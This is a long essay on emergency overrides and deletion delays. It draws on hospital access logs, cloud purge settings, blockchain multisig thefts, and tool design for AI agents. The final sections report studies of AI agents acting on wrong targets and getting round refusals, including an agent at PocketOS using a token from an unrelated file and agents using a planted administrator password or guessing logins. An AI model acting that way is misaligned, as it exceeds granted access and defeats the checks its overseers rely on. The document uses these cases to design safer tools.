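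In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital where staff relied heavily on exceptions to the normal rules. They found the exceptions "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". They also concluded that nobody could realistically check the log for misuse, because it was huge and the recorded reasons were either standard phrases or uninformative.

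The problem remained fifteen years later. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) explain that when hospital staff can authorise their own access, the logs grow so large that it is hard to judge by hand which accesses were legitimate.

Hystad reports a 2009 study by Røstad of eight hospitals in central Norway that had two kinds of override. One was for emergencies. The other covered legitimate work that the access rules hadn't foreseen, which was common because patients moved between departments as their diagnoses changed. In one month, staff used the general override 54,096 times, or for 17% of all record views. They used the emergency override 67 times. (Hystad gives this as 0.07% of views, but the counts work out at about 0.02%.)

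A reviewer could read 67 cases in a day or two, and Norwegian guidance requires hospitals to follow up every use of the emergency override. A separate route for ordinary exceptions probably helped keep emergency overrides rare. Hospitals also commonly make the emergency override more demanding, for instance by asking for the password again or opening only part of the record at a time. But use of the general override had grown far beyond what anyone could check by hand.

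At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, the general override accounted for about 15% of the documents staff opened. A third of the override's heaviest users didn't make a conscious choice when they picked a reason from the list. In interviews with 17 frequent users, about half called the override irritating and the other half said people got used to it.

Norway's national auditor, Riksrevisjonen, examined four hospital trusts in *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*. All four had written procedures for routine log checks, but none carried out systematic checks on its own initiative. They made few checks, mostly at patients' request. The record system accepted any word, or even a single character, as a reason for access.

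At one of the trusts, the University Hospital of North Norway, a single override also opened the patient's record to other staff for 24 hours. Those staff used normal access, so a count of overrides would not have included them. A deletion system could have a similar flaw if approving one purge left the whole team able to run more.

### Reasons people give to get past the question

In July 2013, the Hospital Italiano in Buenos Aires began asking staff for a reason whenever its rules couldn't connect them with the patient whose record they wanted. Alassia, Benítez and colleagues (2015), in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, analysed the next year's 20.5 million accesses. The rules covered 85% of them, so the hospital asked for a reason about three million times, or more than 8,000 times a day.

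Staff could choose a reason from a list or type their own. Of the about 1.06 million typed reasons, 52% were nonsense or acronyms with no clear meaning. Over the year, fewer people typed a reason and more chose "patient under my care", which took only two clicks. Alassia and colleagues compare this to the way doctors stop paying attention to frequent alerts. They add that the arrival of new trainees every June or July may partly explain why people typed more reasons in the first half of the study.

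The typed reasons did little to help anyone judge individual requests, but the readable ones showed why so many people needed an exception. Nutrition staff accounted for about 204,000 of these, referrals for 132,000 and billing for 125,000. These were ordinary jobs that the access rules had left out, and the hospital planned to extend the rules to cover them.

Portuguese law allows only certain specialists to see genetic test results, so the São João hospital in Porto drew up a list of authorised staff. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open a genetic report saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason to continue. In *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013) counted 5,608 such attempts by the end of 2012. Users gave up after the warning in 45% of them.

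The effect may be smaller than it looks. People outside the authorised group still made 3,071 of the 3,638 successful views, or 84%, the same share as before the warning existed. Some of the abandoned attempts may also have been false starts. Most people who gave up closed the browser, and Ferreira and colleagues wonder whether some mistook the warning for an error and tried again.

The reasons reveal habits. "Urgency" was the most common, at 40% of overrides. The three people who used the override most each had a favourite answer:

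- One claimed urgency in 134 of 137 overrides.
- Another claimed to belong to the authorised group all 131 times.
- The third typed that they had requested the patient's test 124 times.

If the second person belonged in the group, an administrator could have added them after the first few overrides, and if not, a reviewer should have questioned the overrides long before the 131st. In 52% of the reasons that users typed themselves, the user claimed to be the patient's doctor and to have ordered the test. The hospital could check that claim against its own records without asking anyone, although the law might have to change before it could give those doctors normal access.

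### Medicine cabinets

Many hospital wards keep medicines in a computer-controlled cabinet. Normally a pharmacist checks a prescription before the cabinet releases the drug to a nurse. An override lets the nurse take it without that check, which can save a patient who would die waiting.

In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville went to get a patient the sedative Versed. The drug cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam, so the nurse couldn't find it. The nurse switched to the override, typed the first two letters of the brand name, and took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles. The patient died. The nurse later told Tennessee's nursing board that staff used overrides every day.

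A pharmacist had already approved the sedative, so the nurse could have obtained it without an override. The normal screen would have listed only the drugs approved for that patient, but the override listed many others, including the one that killed the patient. An override meant to save time can also remove a protection against choosing the wrong item, which is another reason for a purge request to give the exact identifier of one resource.

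Unnecessary overrides have been found at more than one hospital. In *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides*, Paterson, Manning and Schmidt (2022) studied a paediatric emergency department, where one would expect many emergencies. They found that staff often made avoidable overrides when no patient needed the medicine immediately.

A surgical intensive care unit at a US Veterans Affairs hospital tried to reduce its overrides. *Implementation of Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) Initiatives* describes the 60-week study, which covered 1,783 overrides for 616 patients between January 2019 and February 2020. The hospital taught nurses individually, introduced a list of medicines eligible for override, and restricted nurses' override privileges. The researchers checked whether the override rate changed after each step.

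| Measure | Effect on the main override rate | Effect on fentanyl infusion bags |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one teaching | Significant fall (*p* < 0.0001) | Significant fall (*p* = 0.003) |
| List of eligible medicines | No significant change (*p* = 0.366) | No significant change |
| Restricted privileges | No significant change (*p* = 0.414) | Significant fall (*p* = 0.017) |

The main override rate mostly covered controlled drugs and antibiotics. The study also tracked all medicines in the cabinet from November 2019, and their monthly override rate fell from 7.63% to 2.90%.

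Teaching has the best evidence of the three measures, but it came first and the improvement after it lasted, so the later measures may have had fewer unnecessary overrides left to prevent. The study also compared one unit with itself over 60 weeks, and other changes during that time may have affected the results. Restricting privileges did reduce overrides for fentanyl bags, which nurses overrode most often. Restrictions may work better when a hospital aims them at the main source of the problem rather than at everything.

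### Software that skips recovery by default

In hospitals, someone must at least press a button for each override, but in software one person can write the override into a configuration file, and every later deletion will use it.

HashiCorp's Terraform creates and removes cloud resources according to a written description. When a customer removes a key vault using version 4 of Terraform's Azure plug-in, Terraform by default deletes the vault and then purges it. If the account has permission to purge and purge protection is off, the vault can be gone by the time the command finishes.

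Terraform's default for AWS Secrets Manager is safer, with a recovery window of 30 days. Customers can choose a window of 7 to 30 days, or 0, which deletes the secret permanently. Because a deleted secret's name stays blocked during the window, a team that rebuilds its test system every day has a strong reason to choose 0. If that team's template later becomes the basis for a production system, the production secrets will have no recovery window either.

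Neither shortcut requires a reason or a second approver. A company that counts only requests made through its official override procedure could report an override rate of zero while Terraform purges secrets every night. It should instead use the cloud provider's activity log to count every purge before the normal window ends. It can also keep the 0 setting out of shared templates and have an automated check reject it in any production configuration.

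People who supervise AI coding agents get frequent requests to approve small actions, such as running a command or changing a file. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user will approve more than 900 others for each dangerous one, and may be approving by reflex when it arrives.

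Anthropic also found that people skip the prompts more often as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That can work for a mistake in a program, which the user can correct afterwards, but stepping in after an immediate purge is too late.

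### Making ordinary work faster

The most direct remedy is to find out why people are in a hurry. In Buenos Aires, the three most common kinds of typed reasons made up 43% of the total, so a few new rules could have removed a large share of the exceptions. A company can sort its last 200 overrides by cause in an afternoon, and will probably find that a few causes explain most of them.

Suppose 1,500 of the 1,980 ordinary overrides in the earlier example come from nightly rebuilds of test systems. The company creates an expedited path for them, in which a program checks that each resource belongs to a test project and is less than a day old. Reviewers then have 580 overrides to review instead of 2,080, and the share that are genuine rises from 4.8% to 17%. Giving each new resource a different name would make many of these purges unnecessary.

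Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, had a similar shortcut. Developers could add the tag TBR ("to be reviewed") to put a change into the shared code before anyone had reviewed it. In 2021 the project withdrew the tag and made review mandatory. It also provided a program that can approve certain easily verified changes, such as a clean reversal of a recent one, so developers can undo a faulty change quickly without waiting for a colleague.

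Reducing the number of permission prompts can also help with AI agents. Anthropic reported in 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections it can reach, cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Users can then give more attention to the remaining prompts, but this only helps if the sandbox keeps the agent away from anything valuable. An agent with a production token inside its sandbox could still delete a production database without asking.

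A company can also narrow the list of resources eligible for an override. The Veterans Affairs study gives only limited support for this, since its list had no measurable effect. People can ignore the list unless the software enforces it, and even then they may look for another operation that does the same thing. The company should therefore narrow the list after it has fixed the ordinary delays.

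### Telling people about their own overrides

Individual teaching worked well in the Veterans Affairs study, and a trial at a large US academic medical centre suggests that an email can work too. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* followed 444 employees whom a monitoring system had caught opening patients' records without permission in 2018. On the night of the access, the hospital emailed 219 of them, chosen at random, to say that they had opened a record with no known work-related purpose and that this violated the patient's privacy. About 2% of the emailed employees opened records without permission again, compared with about 40% of the others.

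Unlike those employees, who had broken a rule, someone who uses an override for ordinary work may have permission. The tone should be different, but messaging the person promptly could still help. The sender might list what the person purged, repeat the written condition for an override, and ask why the normal route was too slow. The person is more likely to answer accurately the same day than at a quarterly review.

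Publishing each team's override rate takes little effort, but none of these studies tested it on its own. Publishing only the rates could encourage teams to hide their overrides. A more useful report would also give the share of overrides that reviewers judged genuine and the most common cause of the rest. Readers could then see, for example, that one team has twice another's rate because it runs the nightly rebuilds, and that it needs a better tool rather than a reprimand.

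### Reviewing more cases than anyone can read

A random sample is a good way to measure how routine overrides have become. If a reviewer reads 100 of the 2,080 overrides and finds five genuine emergencies, the true share of emergencies is very likely below about 12%, and the company knows it has a problem without reading the rest. But the same sample would probably miss all five hostile purges, as the earlier figures showed.

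To find those, the company needs software that filters out ordinary cases. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes a way to do this for hospitals. The University of Michigan Health System logged more than four million accesses to patient records in one week. Fabbri and LeFevre's software looks for a connection between the patient and the employee, such as an appointment, and leaves reviewers with the accesses it can't explain. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026), such explanations could account for more than 94% of accesses.

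Even with 94% of accesses explained, a hospital with four million a week would have up to 240,000 unexplained, so reviewers also need a way to rank those. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital in which software scored about 7.3 million accesses against eight suspicious patterns. It gave 150 an especially high score, and the hospital passed 29 to department managers for further action. Ranking made the work manageable, but these figures don't show how much misuse the software missed.

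Another method is to compare people with colleagues who do similar work. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) applied this method to the break-glass log of the Academic Medical Center, a large Dutch hospital. The researchers divided users into groups, drew simple charts of how each user and group behaved, and measured how much each user differed from their peers. Experts at the hospital found the charts easy to understand and useful for investigating suspicious behaviour.

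Comparing engineers with their teammates would pick out someone who purges ten times as many databases as anyone else on the team. It could miss a team in which everyone uses the override every day, because nobody would look unusual. A company should therefore also compare each team's override use with its past use and with the number of emergencies it had.

For deletions, an automatic explanation might be that the resource was an exact copy, or that the program deleting it had created it an hour earlier. The program that produces the explanation should get these facts from the storage system's records, not from labels the requester can edit. Otherwise, an intruder could label a production database "test" and have the purge set aside as routine.

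### Withdrawing powers that people no longer need

Riksrevisjonen found that none of the four Norwegian trusts systematically removed people's access when they changed jobs within the trust. At several trusts, some staff had access they didn't know they had. Over time, leftover access increases the number of people who can use an override and the number of accounts worth stealing.

It would be better to base override access on a person's current job and participation in drills than on how recently they used it. Someone who changes jobs or misses two drills in a row would lose access until they had practised again. Withdrawing access after six months without use would reward people for using the override unnecessarily, and a person on call for rare emergencies may go years without needing it.

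### When a low rate is a bad sign

A company may reduce its override rate by making people afraid to use the override. Hystad cites two surveys of Norwegian health workers that suggest this can happen. In one, 5.1% of 395 respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would log the access. In the other, 14.7% of 264 respondents agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they needed professionally. The questions differed, so the figures don't show that the fear was growing.

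The 45% of attempts that users abandoned in Porto could include similar cases, since the log doesn't record why they stopped. Some of those users were probably just curious, and the warning protected patients from them. Others may have been doctors who needed the result.

The rate can also fall because the normal rules have become too loose. Staff at Sørlandet, a hospital in southern Norway, complained that they had to use exceptions too often, and the hospital gave them wider normal access than it had originally wanted. Similarly, if a company shortened every deletion window from 30 days to one, hardly anyone would need the override, but far fewer mistakes would be recoverable. People may also bypass the override by using someone else's account. Riksrevisjonen reports that staff at two of the four trusts had lent each other usernames and passwords.

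To tell these cases apart, the company needs a count of emergencies that doesn't come from the override log. Suppose its incident records show 100 situations in a year that met the written condition for an override, but people used it in only 40. Reviewers should find out what happened in the other 60. If a freeze solved 50 of them, the low rate is a good sign. If people knew they needed the override in the other ten but waited because they feared the review, the company has to change how it treats people who use the override.

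A reviewer should distinguish an honest mistake from a false reason. If an engineer purged a file because the logs wrongly suggested that an intruder was reading it, the company has learned of a fault in its logs, and punishing the engineer would teach others to wait next time. An engineer who falsely reported an intruder to free up a name sooner has made every later report of an intruder harder to believe.

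For the same reason, a company shouldn't aim for an override rate of zero, since staff could meet that target by not using the override in real emergencies.

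## Who may cancel, shorten or skip a pending deletion

A company should let many people cancel a pending deletion but only a few shorten the wait, because a mistaken purge can destroy data permanently, while a needless cancellation usually just uses some storage and delays the deletion by a few days. Using the earlier figures, keeping a database for another 30 days costs $600 and losing it costs $500,000, so one mistaken purge costs more than 800 times as much as a needless cancellation.

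The person who notices a mistake is often not in charge. Crane saw the loss at PocketOS almost immediately, then spent most of two days trying to reach someone who could reverse it. If cancelling a deletion needs a manager's approval, finding the manager uses up part of the delay.

### When a cancellation does harm

Cancelling a pending deletion is safe only if keeping the data hurts nobody. A sales team that wants to keep a former customer's details could cancel the deletion each time it was scheduled, so the customer's right to erasure would depend on the sales team. A manager could keep a colleague's private messages for use in a dispute, long after the company had promised to destroy them. An intruder who is still copying an archive would also benefit if someone cancelled its deletion.

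Cancelling is much less tempting if it only stops the purge and leaves the data hidden, because the sales team then can't use the details it has saved. Restoring access should be a separate step that fewer people can take.

The system should record who cancelled each deletion, why, and what would settle whether to delete the data. Without a recorded reason, a reviewer can't tell a lawyer preserving evidence for a court from a manager pursuing a grudge, because both cancellations have the same effect on the data. If the deletion began with someone's erasure request, the company should also tell that person about the cancellation.

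The number of holds should be limited per deletion, not per person. Otherwise, five colleagues who can each delay a purge by seven days could together delay it by 35. In the earlier UK timeline, with three days to confirm the requester's identity and a 14-day window, one seven-day hold moves the purge to day 24. A second would move it to day 31, and the legal deadline can be as short as 28 days. Anyone could therefore be allowed to place the first hold, but a second should require a decision from the company's privacy officer.

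Someone whose erasure request has stalled needs to be able to appeal to a person who had no part in the cancellation, and that person should have to decide before the legal deadline. If no decision comes, the safer default is to keep a company's own database until somebody decides, but to delete a customer's personal data after a final alert, unless a litigation hold or another legal duty requires keeping it.

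### Six powers and six roles

The table is a starting point for a medium-sized company. "Owner" means the person accountable for the data, and "restore" means giving ordinary users access again.

| Role | Request | Cancel | Extend | Shorten or skip | Change the window | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Yes | Yes | Once | May ask | No | May ask |
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Once | May ask or veto | May propose | Yes |
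| Security staff | Yes | Yes | Once | One of several approvers | One of several approvers | No |
| Privacy officer | Yes | No, but hears appeals | Yes, with a reason | One of several approvers | One of several approvers | No |
| Provider | Only with notice | Deletions it started | If it suspects an attack | No | May lengthen it | At the owner's request |
| AI agent | Yes, with the full wait | Yes | Once | No | No | No |

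Requesters can cancel their own mistaken deletions without waiting for anyone. They can't skip the delay, because then one stolen login or hasty request would be enough to destroy the data. The data may also belong to another team, so its owner decides who gets it back.

The owner knows best what the data are worth, but can only veto an early purge, not approve it. The system alerts the owner during an override's reduced wait, and that check adds little protection if the owner has already approved the request.

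Security staff can cancel any deletion because they often see an attack first, perhaps at night. They have no reason to reopen a payroll archive to its users. The privacy officer doesn't cancel deletions because they hear appeals against cancellations.

A provider's staff can't tell whether a customer still needs a database, and an impostor can call them posing as the customer. Railway's refusal to speed up a deletion inconvenienced the customer who asked, but it would also block the same request from an intruder. The notice requirement is for cases like UniSuper's, where the provider started the deletion itself.

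An AI agent may request a deletion because the full wait gives people time to catch a bad request. It may not shorten that wait, because it might act on a guess about what it is deleting, as the agent at PocketOS did. The agent's tools and the storage system have to enforce these limits, because a "no" in a table doesn't stop an agent that finds a more powerful credential in a file.

In a small company, one person may be owner, security staff and privacy officer at once, so approvals from all three roles count as only one. The company could ask an outside adviser to be the second approver, or let no one shorten the delay.

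### Splitting the powers on AWS

AWS has separate permissions for scheduling and cancelling a key's deletion, but the same people usually get both. The console's "Allow key administrators to delete this key" checkbox grants both, and according to AWS, anyone with full administrator access already has them. A company that wants to separate them has to write its own policy.

Someone with permission to both schedule and cancel key deletions can shorten a wait, even though AWS has no command for it. Suppose an administrator schedules a key for deletion in 30 days, and an intruder takes over the account the next day. The intruder can cancel that request and make a new one with a seven-day wait, which moves the deletion from day 30 to day 8. Someone with only the cancelling permission can't do this.

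That permission is also fairly safe to grant widely, because a key is disabled after its deletion is cancelled. Everyone on call could be allowed to cancel a deletion, with permission to re-enable the key limited to a few people.

AWS also lets a company limit which waiting periods a caller may choose. An example policy from AWS denies any request for a wait of 21 days or less, so callers can choose only 22 to 30 days. Under that policy, the intruder could move the purge no earlier than day 23.

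Another condition depends on when the key was last used. AWS's example blocks scheduling the deletion of a key used in the past 90 days, which can prevent a mistake before the deletion window opens. It also blocks disabling such a key. This is a problem in an attack, because a key that an intruder is using has been used recently, and the company needs to disable it to stop that use. It would be better to apply the condition only to deletion. AWS also warns customers not to rely only on the date of last use, and advises them to disable an apparently unused key before deleting it and watch for failed attempts to use it.

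Someone who can edit the policy can remove any of these conditions. The key administrator in AWS's sample policy, for example, could remove the 22-day minimum and then schedule a seven-day deletion. The company should put the minimum in an organisation-wide rule that administrators of individual accounts can't change.

### How many approvals an early purge should need

Suppose five people hold keys to the override. In a given year each has a 5% chance of losing control of their key to an attacker, and at any time each has a 70% chance of being reachable within the hour. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least *k* of *n* people are in a given condition is:

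Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *k* to *n*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* people from *n*. Setting *p* to 0.05 gives the risk that an attacker controls enough keys, and setting it to 0.7 gives the chance that enough people respond.

| Approvals needed | An attacker controls enough keys | Enough people respond within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 99.8% |
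| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 97% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 17% |

The rule in the top row is good for cancelling but terrible for purging. If an attacker with one key can only make a needless cancellation, at $600, the expected cost is about $136 a year. If that key can also purge a $500,000 database, the expected cost of a purge is about $113,000 a year.

For purging, the best number of required approvals depends on how much it costs when too few approvers answer within the hour. With one real emergency a year and the same $500,000 database, requiring three approvals is cheapest if missing the hour costs between about $1,800 and $81,000. Four are cheaper just below that range, and two are cheaper above it.

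Adding keyholders can work better than lowering the threshold. If four of nine keyholders must approve, an attacker has a 0.064% chance of success, and there is a 97.5% chance that enough keyholders respond in an emergency. Approval is then as easy to get as with two of five, and an attack is about 35 times less likely to succeed, but the company must train four more people and protect four more keys. An on-call rota also helps. If each of the original five keyholders were reachable 90% of the time, at least four would respond in 92% of emergencies instead of 53%.

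All these figures assume that attackers have to defeat the keyholders one at a time. An attacker might instead send all five the same misleading request. If the request has a 50% chance of fooling each keyholder, there is an 81% chance that at least two will approve it and a 19% chance that at least four will. If the attacker tries three different requests, the chance of getting at least four approvals on at least one of them is 46%.

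Even that calculation may be too optimistic, because it treats each person's judgement as independent. If all five read the same false description, whatever convinces one will probably convince the others, so requiring more approvals adds very little protection.

### Drift's two approvals

Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, lost an estimated $295 million (Drift, 2026) on 1 April 2026 because people with valid keys approved something they had misunderstood. Any two members of a five-person council could change the service's most powerful settings, with immediate effect.

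The attackers prepared for weeks. According to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, they posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to win trust. They then persuaded council members to approve transactions that looked routine but would hand over administrative control. Nobody stole the members' keys, according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026). The approvals had no expiry date, so the attackers could collect them and use them later.

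On 27 March Drift moved to a new council set-up because a member had changed. This made the attackers' existing approvals useless, but by 30 March they had obtained enough new ones. BlockSec suggests that the handover may even have helped them, since members expect unusual administrative requests during a handover.

Accounts differ on what else changed that day. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In USD 285 Million Heist* (2026) reports that the move introduced the two-of-five rule with no timelock, removing the delay in which someone could have intervened. BlockSec says two approvals were also enough under the old council, and doesn't mention an earlier delay. Both agree that there was no delay when the attackers struck.

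The attackers took control at about 16:05 UTC on 1 April and withdrew the money in roughly 12 minutes. Drift paused the service at 18:31, nearly two and a half hours after the takeover.

A four-of-five rule would have forced the attackers to fool two more people. That might have stopped them, or only slowed them down, since they had replaced two lost approvals in three days. A 24-hour wait after approval, during which any one member could cancel the change, would have been a stronger protection. At least three members hadn't knowingly agreed to anything, and with the 70% figure from the example, the chance of reaching at least one of three people within any given hour is 97%.

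An alert helps only if the people who receive it understand what the change will do. Beanstalk's developers had a day to stop a proposal they found strange, but they let it run. An alert should state the effect of the approved change, such as "this gives an unknown account full control". The system should work out that effect from the change itself, not copy the requester's description.

Under Drift's plans for reopening, council members will approve transactions only on devices they use for nothing else, and will check the contents outside the program that requests approval. Critical changes will have timelocks and immediate alerts, and Drift will disable the feature that kept old approvals valid.

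A company can apply the same rules to early purges. Approvers should see the resource's name, size and last use, taken directly from the storage system, on a separate device. Any change to the list of approvers should void existing approvals. The company could also suspend early purges for a few days afterwards, while still letting anyone cancel a pending deletion.

The theft also shows that someone with the power to stop a transfer may not use it. Circle, which issues the dollar-backed coin USDC, could have frozen stolen USDC as it moved between blockchains. Four Pillars (2026) found that Circle did not immediately freeze the funds in the hours after the attack, although security firms were publicly raising the alarm. Drift later reported three frozen transfers worth about 3.36 million USDC, out of the 71.4 million the attackers had taken. Anyone who can cancel a pending operation therefore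 needs a deadline for responding and written criteria for when to act, or the power may go unused while people debate it.

Wormhole, a service for moving assets between blockchains, automatically held back two of the attackers' transfers until late July. The transfers were worth about $5.3 million at the prices in Drift's list of losses.

### How quickly different groups act

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) compares how long three kinds of group took to stop attacks on blockchain services: small sets of keyholders, delegated councils with limited mandates, and whole communities acting by vote.

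| Who acted | Timed cases | Median time to containment | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small set of keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The order is believable, since assembling a council takes longer than finding one or two keyholders, and holding a vote takes longer still. The exact times are based on little evidence. The dataset has 705 incidents, of which 601 were technical attacks that an emergency power might have limited, and somebody intervened in 130 (137 according to the online summary, *Legitimate Overrides*). Elem and Talmon could verify the timing and outcome of only 52 interventions. They relied on published reviews and similar records, and teams that publish careful reviews may also be better prepared than most.

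The figures measure response time from the first credible alert, so they leave out the time taken to detect the attack. In the 2022 theft from Ronin, a blockchain built for a game, nobody detected the loss for six days. Most of the interventions were also pauses and freezes. Deciding whether to destroy something permanently should take longer, because nobody can reverse the destruction.

In two of the five voting cases, someone else had already frozen the money, so the last column is weak evidence that votes work best. After thieves took $220 million from Cetus, a trading service on the Sui blockchain, the computers that run Sui blocked transactions from the thieves' addresses, which held back $162 million. The community then voted, with 90.9% in favour, to recover it. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that their voting cases are few and mixed, and that several were recoveries rather than attempts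 to stop an attack in progress. An earlier coding of the cases on the project's website gives votes a success rate of 77%, so the figure is sensitive to how the researchers classify a few events.

A company shouldn't set a reduced wait of 30 minutes based on the median for small groups, because half of them took longer. When the interventions were sorted by how much of a system they stopped, the medians were 90 and 114 minutes, which suggests that many small groups took much longer than 30 minutes. When thieves stole $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending service, in October 2024, its council took almost two hours from the start of the attack to pause the service on every blockchain it used.

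A fast stop doesn't help if it doesn't cover the operation the attacker is using. Sonic Labs froze the accounts of suspected thieves within two hours of an attack in November 2025. The freeze blocked direct transfers but not another way of moving the money, and the thieves got away with 78.5% of it. The power to stop must also last as long as the danger. In the same wave of attacks, nobody could pause some older pools of money run by Balancer, another trading service, because the period for doing so had ended.

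Elem and Talmon offer a formula for choosing among the groups. In simplified form, the expected cost of giving a group emergency power is:

standing cost + chance of an attack × (time to contain × damage per hour + disruption)

The standing cost is the harm done by the power's mere existence, such as the risk of abuse and the loss of users' trust. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an attack that does $100,000 of damage an hour. The expected annual damage is $5,000 with a small group that takes half an hour to stop the attack, and $15,000 with a council that takes an hour and a half. If both cause the same disruption, the council is the better choice when its standing cost is more than $10,000 a year lower. Elem and Talmon caution that nobody can measure standing costs with much confidence.

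The formula also assumes that damage keeps growing until someone stops it. At Drift the damage was complete in 12 minutes, so neither group would have acted in time. An early purge is even quicker, so a fast canceller helps only during the shortened wait before the purge.

### One person to delay, several to act

One objection to requiring many approvals is that nobody will gather the signatures in time during a crisis. Buterin raised it against his own preference for requiring six of eight council members to overrule a rollup's software. His answer was to let a single member delay withdrawals, as mentioned earlier, which gives the others time to act.

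If each of the eight members has an independent 10% chance of failing, as he assumes, the chance that all of them fail to delay a theft is 1 in 100 million, but the chance that at least one imposes a needless delay is 57%. The proposal makes sense only because a needless delay does limited harm and ends by itself.

Liqwid, a lending service, adopted a similar split in March 2024. Elem and Talmon report that if its price data fail, its core team can halt part of the market within 5 to 15 minutes with a single signature. A separate group can also pause the service, but it needs four signatures.

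A high approval threshold can be dangerous when approval is needed to stop something. L2BEAT asks that at least 75% of a security council's members have to agree before the council can overrule a rollup's software. But L2BEAT's *Stages update* points out that the same threshold becomes a weakness if users rely on the council to undo someone else's harmful act. On OP Mainnet, a large rollup, a foundation could restrict who was allowed to submit and challenge results, and ten of the council's 13 members had to agree to reverse a false result. A dishonest foundation could have bribed four members to do nothing, submitted a false result, waited seven days and taken all the money.

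In general, if an action takes *k* of *n* people, an attacker can block it by winning over:

*n* − *k* + 1

Purging and cancelling should have separate approval thresholds, because a higher threshold makes purging safer but makes a hostile deletion harder to cancel. If cancelling takes four of five keyholders, an attacker can protect a hostile deletion by winning over or locking out any two of them, whereas if any one keyholder can cancel, the attacker has to win over or lock out all five.

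L2BEAT lets groups smaller than the full council pause a rollup, but only if the pause expires and the group must then wait before pausing again. Otherwise, a few bribed council members could keep the pause in place by refusing to lift it. All six rollups affected by the revised requirements made the necessary upgrades, according to The Defiant's *Ethereum’s Buterin Presses for Faster L2 Withdrawals to Curb Bridge Reliance*. Users need a payment network to keep running, which is why ZKsync limits its freezes. A deletion needs less protection from repeated pauses because it has to happen only once, so a single gap between holds is enough.

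For the company with five keyholders, a reasonable rule would require three approvals for an early purge and let a single objection return it to the ordinary wait. The three approvers shouldn't be able to overrule the objection, because if they have already believed a false story, they would probably believe it again. If they still think the emergency is real, they can take their evidence to a senior person who hasn't approved the purge, and use a freeze to limit the harm until that person decides.

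## Delays in tools that AI agents call

An AI agent can delete hundreds of items in the time a person takes to read one alert. Since people catch mistakes no faster than before, the pending-deletion window has to depend on when someone will check the deletions, not on how quickly the agent acts.

Suppose an agent cleans up a company's test systems day and night, and the systems' owner reads the list of pending deletions every Monday morning. A deletion requested just after one check waits seven days for the next one. If the owner may need two more days to investigate and restore the data, the window should be nine days. A faster agent needs the same window but can do more damage between checks, which is a reason to limit how many deletions an agent can schedule. At one deletion every ten seconds, an agent left alone for eight hours makes 2,880.

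### Wrong targets and ways round a refusal

Agents often guess which resource a person means. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a program's code. They worded each task in 32 ways but kept the correct action the same. When the instruction named the target exactly, agents acted on the wrong object in 9.6% of the runs in which they did anything. When the instruction used a vague phrase like "the old one", they did so in 75.1% of such runs.

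The possible damage barely affected how often agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. The study included models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so current agents may guess less often. But a company shouldn't rely on the word "production" in a database's name to make an agent stop.

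An agent may also treat a refusal as an obstacle to its task, as the agent at PocketOS did when it used a token from an unrelated file. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents limited permissions and left an administrator's password in a table. Agents read and used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. But one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. In a task designed to tempt agents into using the password, none found it, but they tried to guess administrator logins in 127 of 288 trials. The database rejected every guess. These were small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

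### A tool with no immediate purge

The table describes a deletion tool that a company could give an agent.

| Call | What the agent supplies | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule a deletion | Exact identifier of one resource; reason | Deletion identifier, purge time, last use, and what depends on the resource |
| Cancel a deletion | Deletion identifier; reason | Confirmation that the purge is off and the data stay hidden until the owner restores them |
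| List pending deletions | Project | Each deletion and its purge time |
| Release a name | Deletion identifier | The pending resource's new name |
| Ask for an early purge | Deletion identifier; reason; links to evidence | A request number and the unchanged purge time |

No call has a parameter for purging immediately, because a model receives a description of each tool's parameters and would see that a "force" option lets it skip the delay. The program that carries out purges should also use a credential the agent can't access, or the agent could bypass the tool.

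The list of dependent programs will sometimes be incomplete, so "No use recorded since 1 March" is more accurate than "nothing depends on this". If a program used the resource within the past day, the tool should pass the request to a person. Asking the agent to confirm adds little, because the agent can confirm as easily as it made the request.

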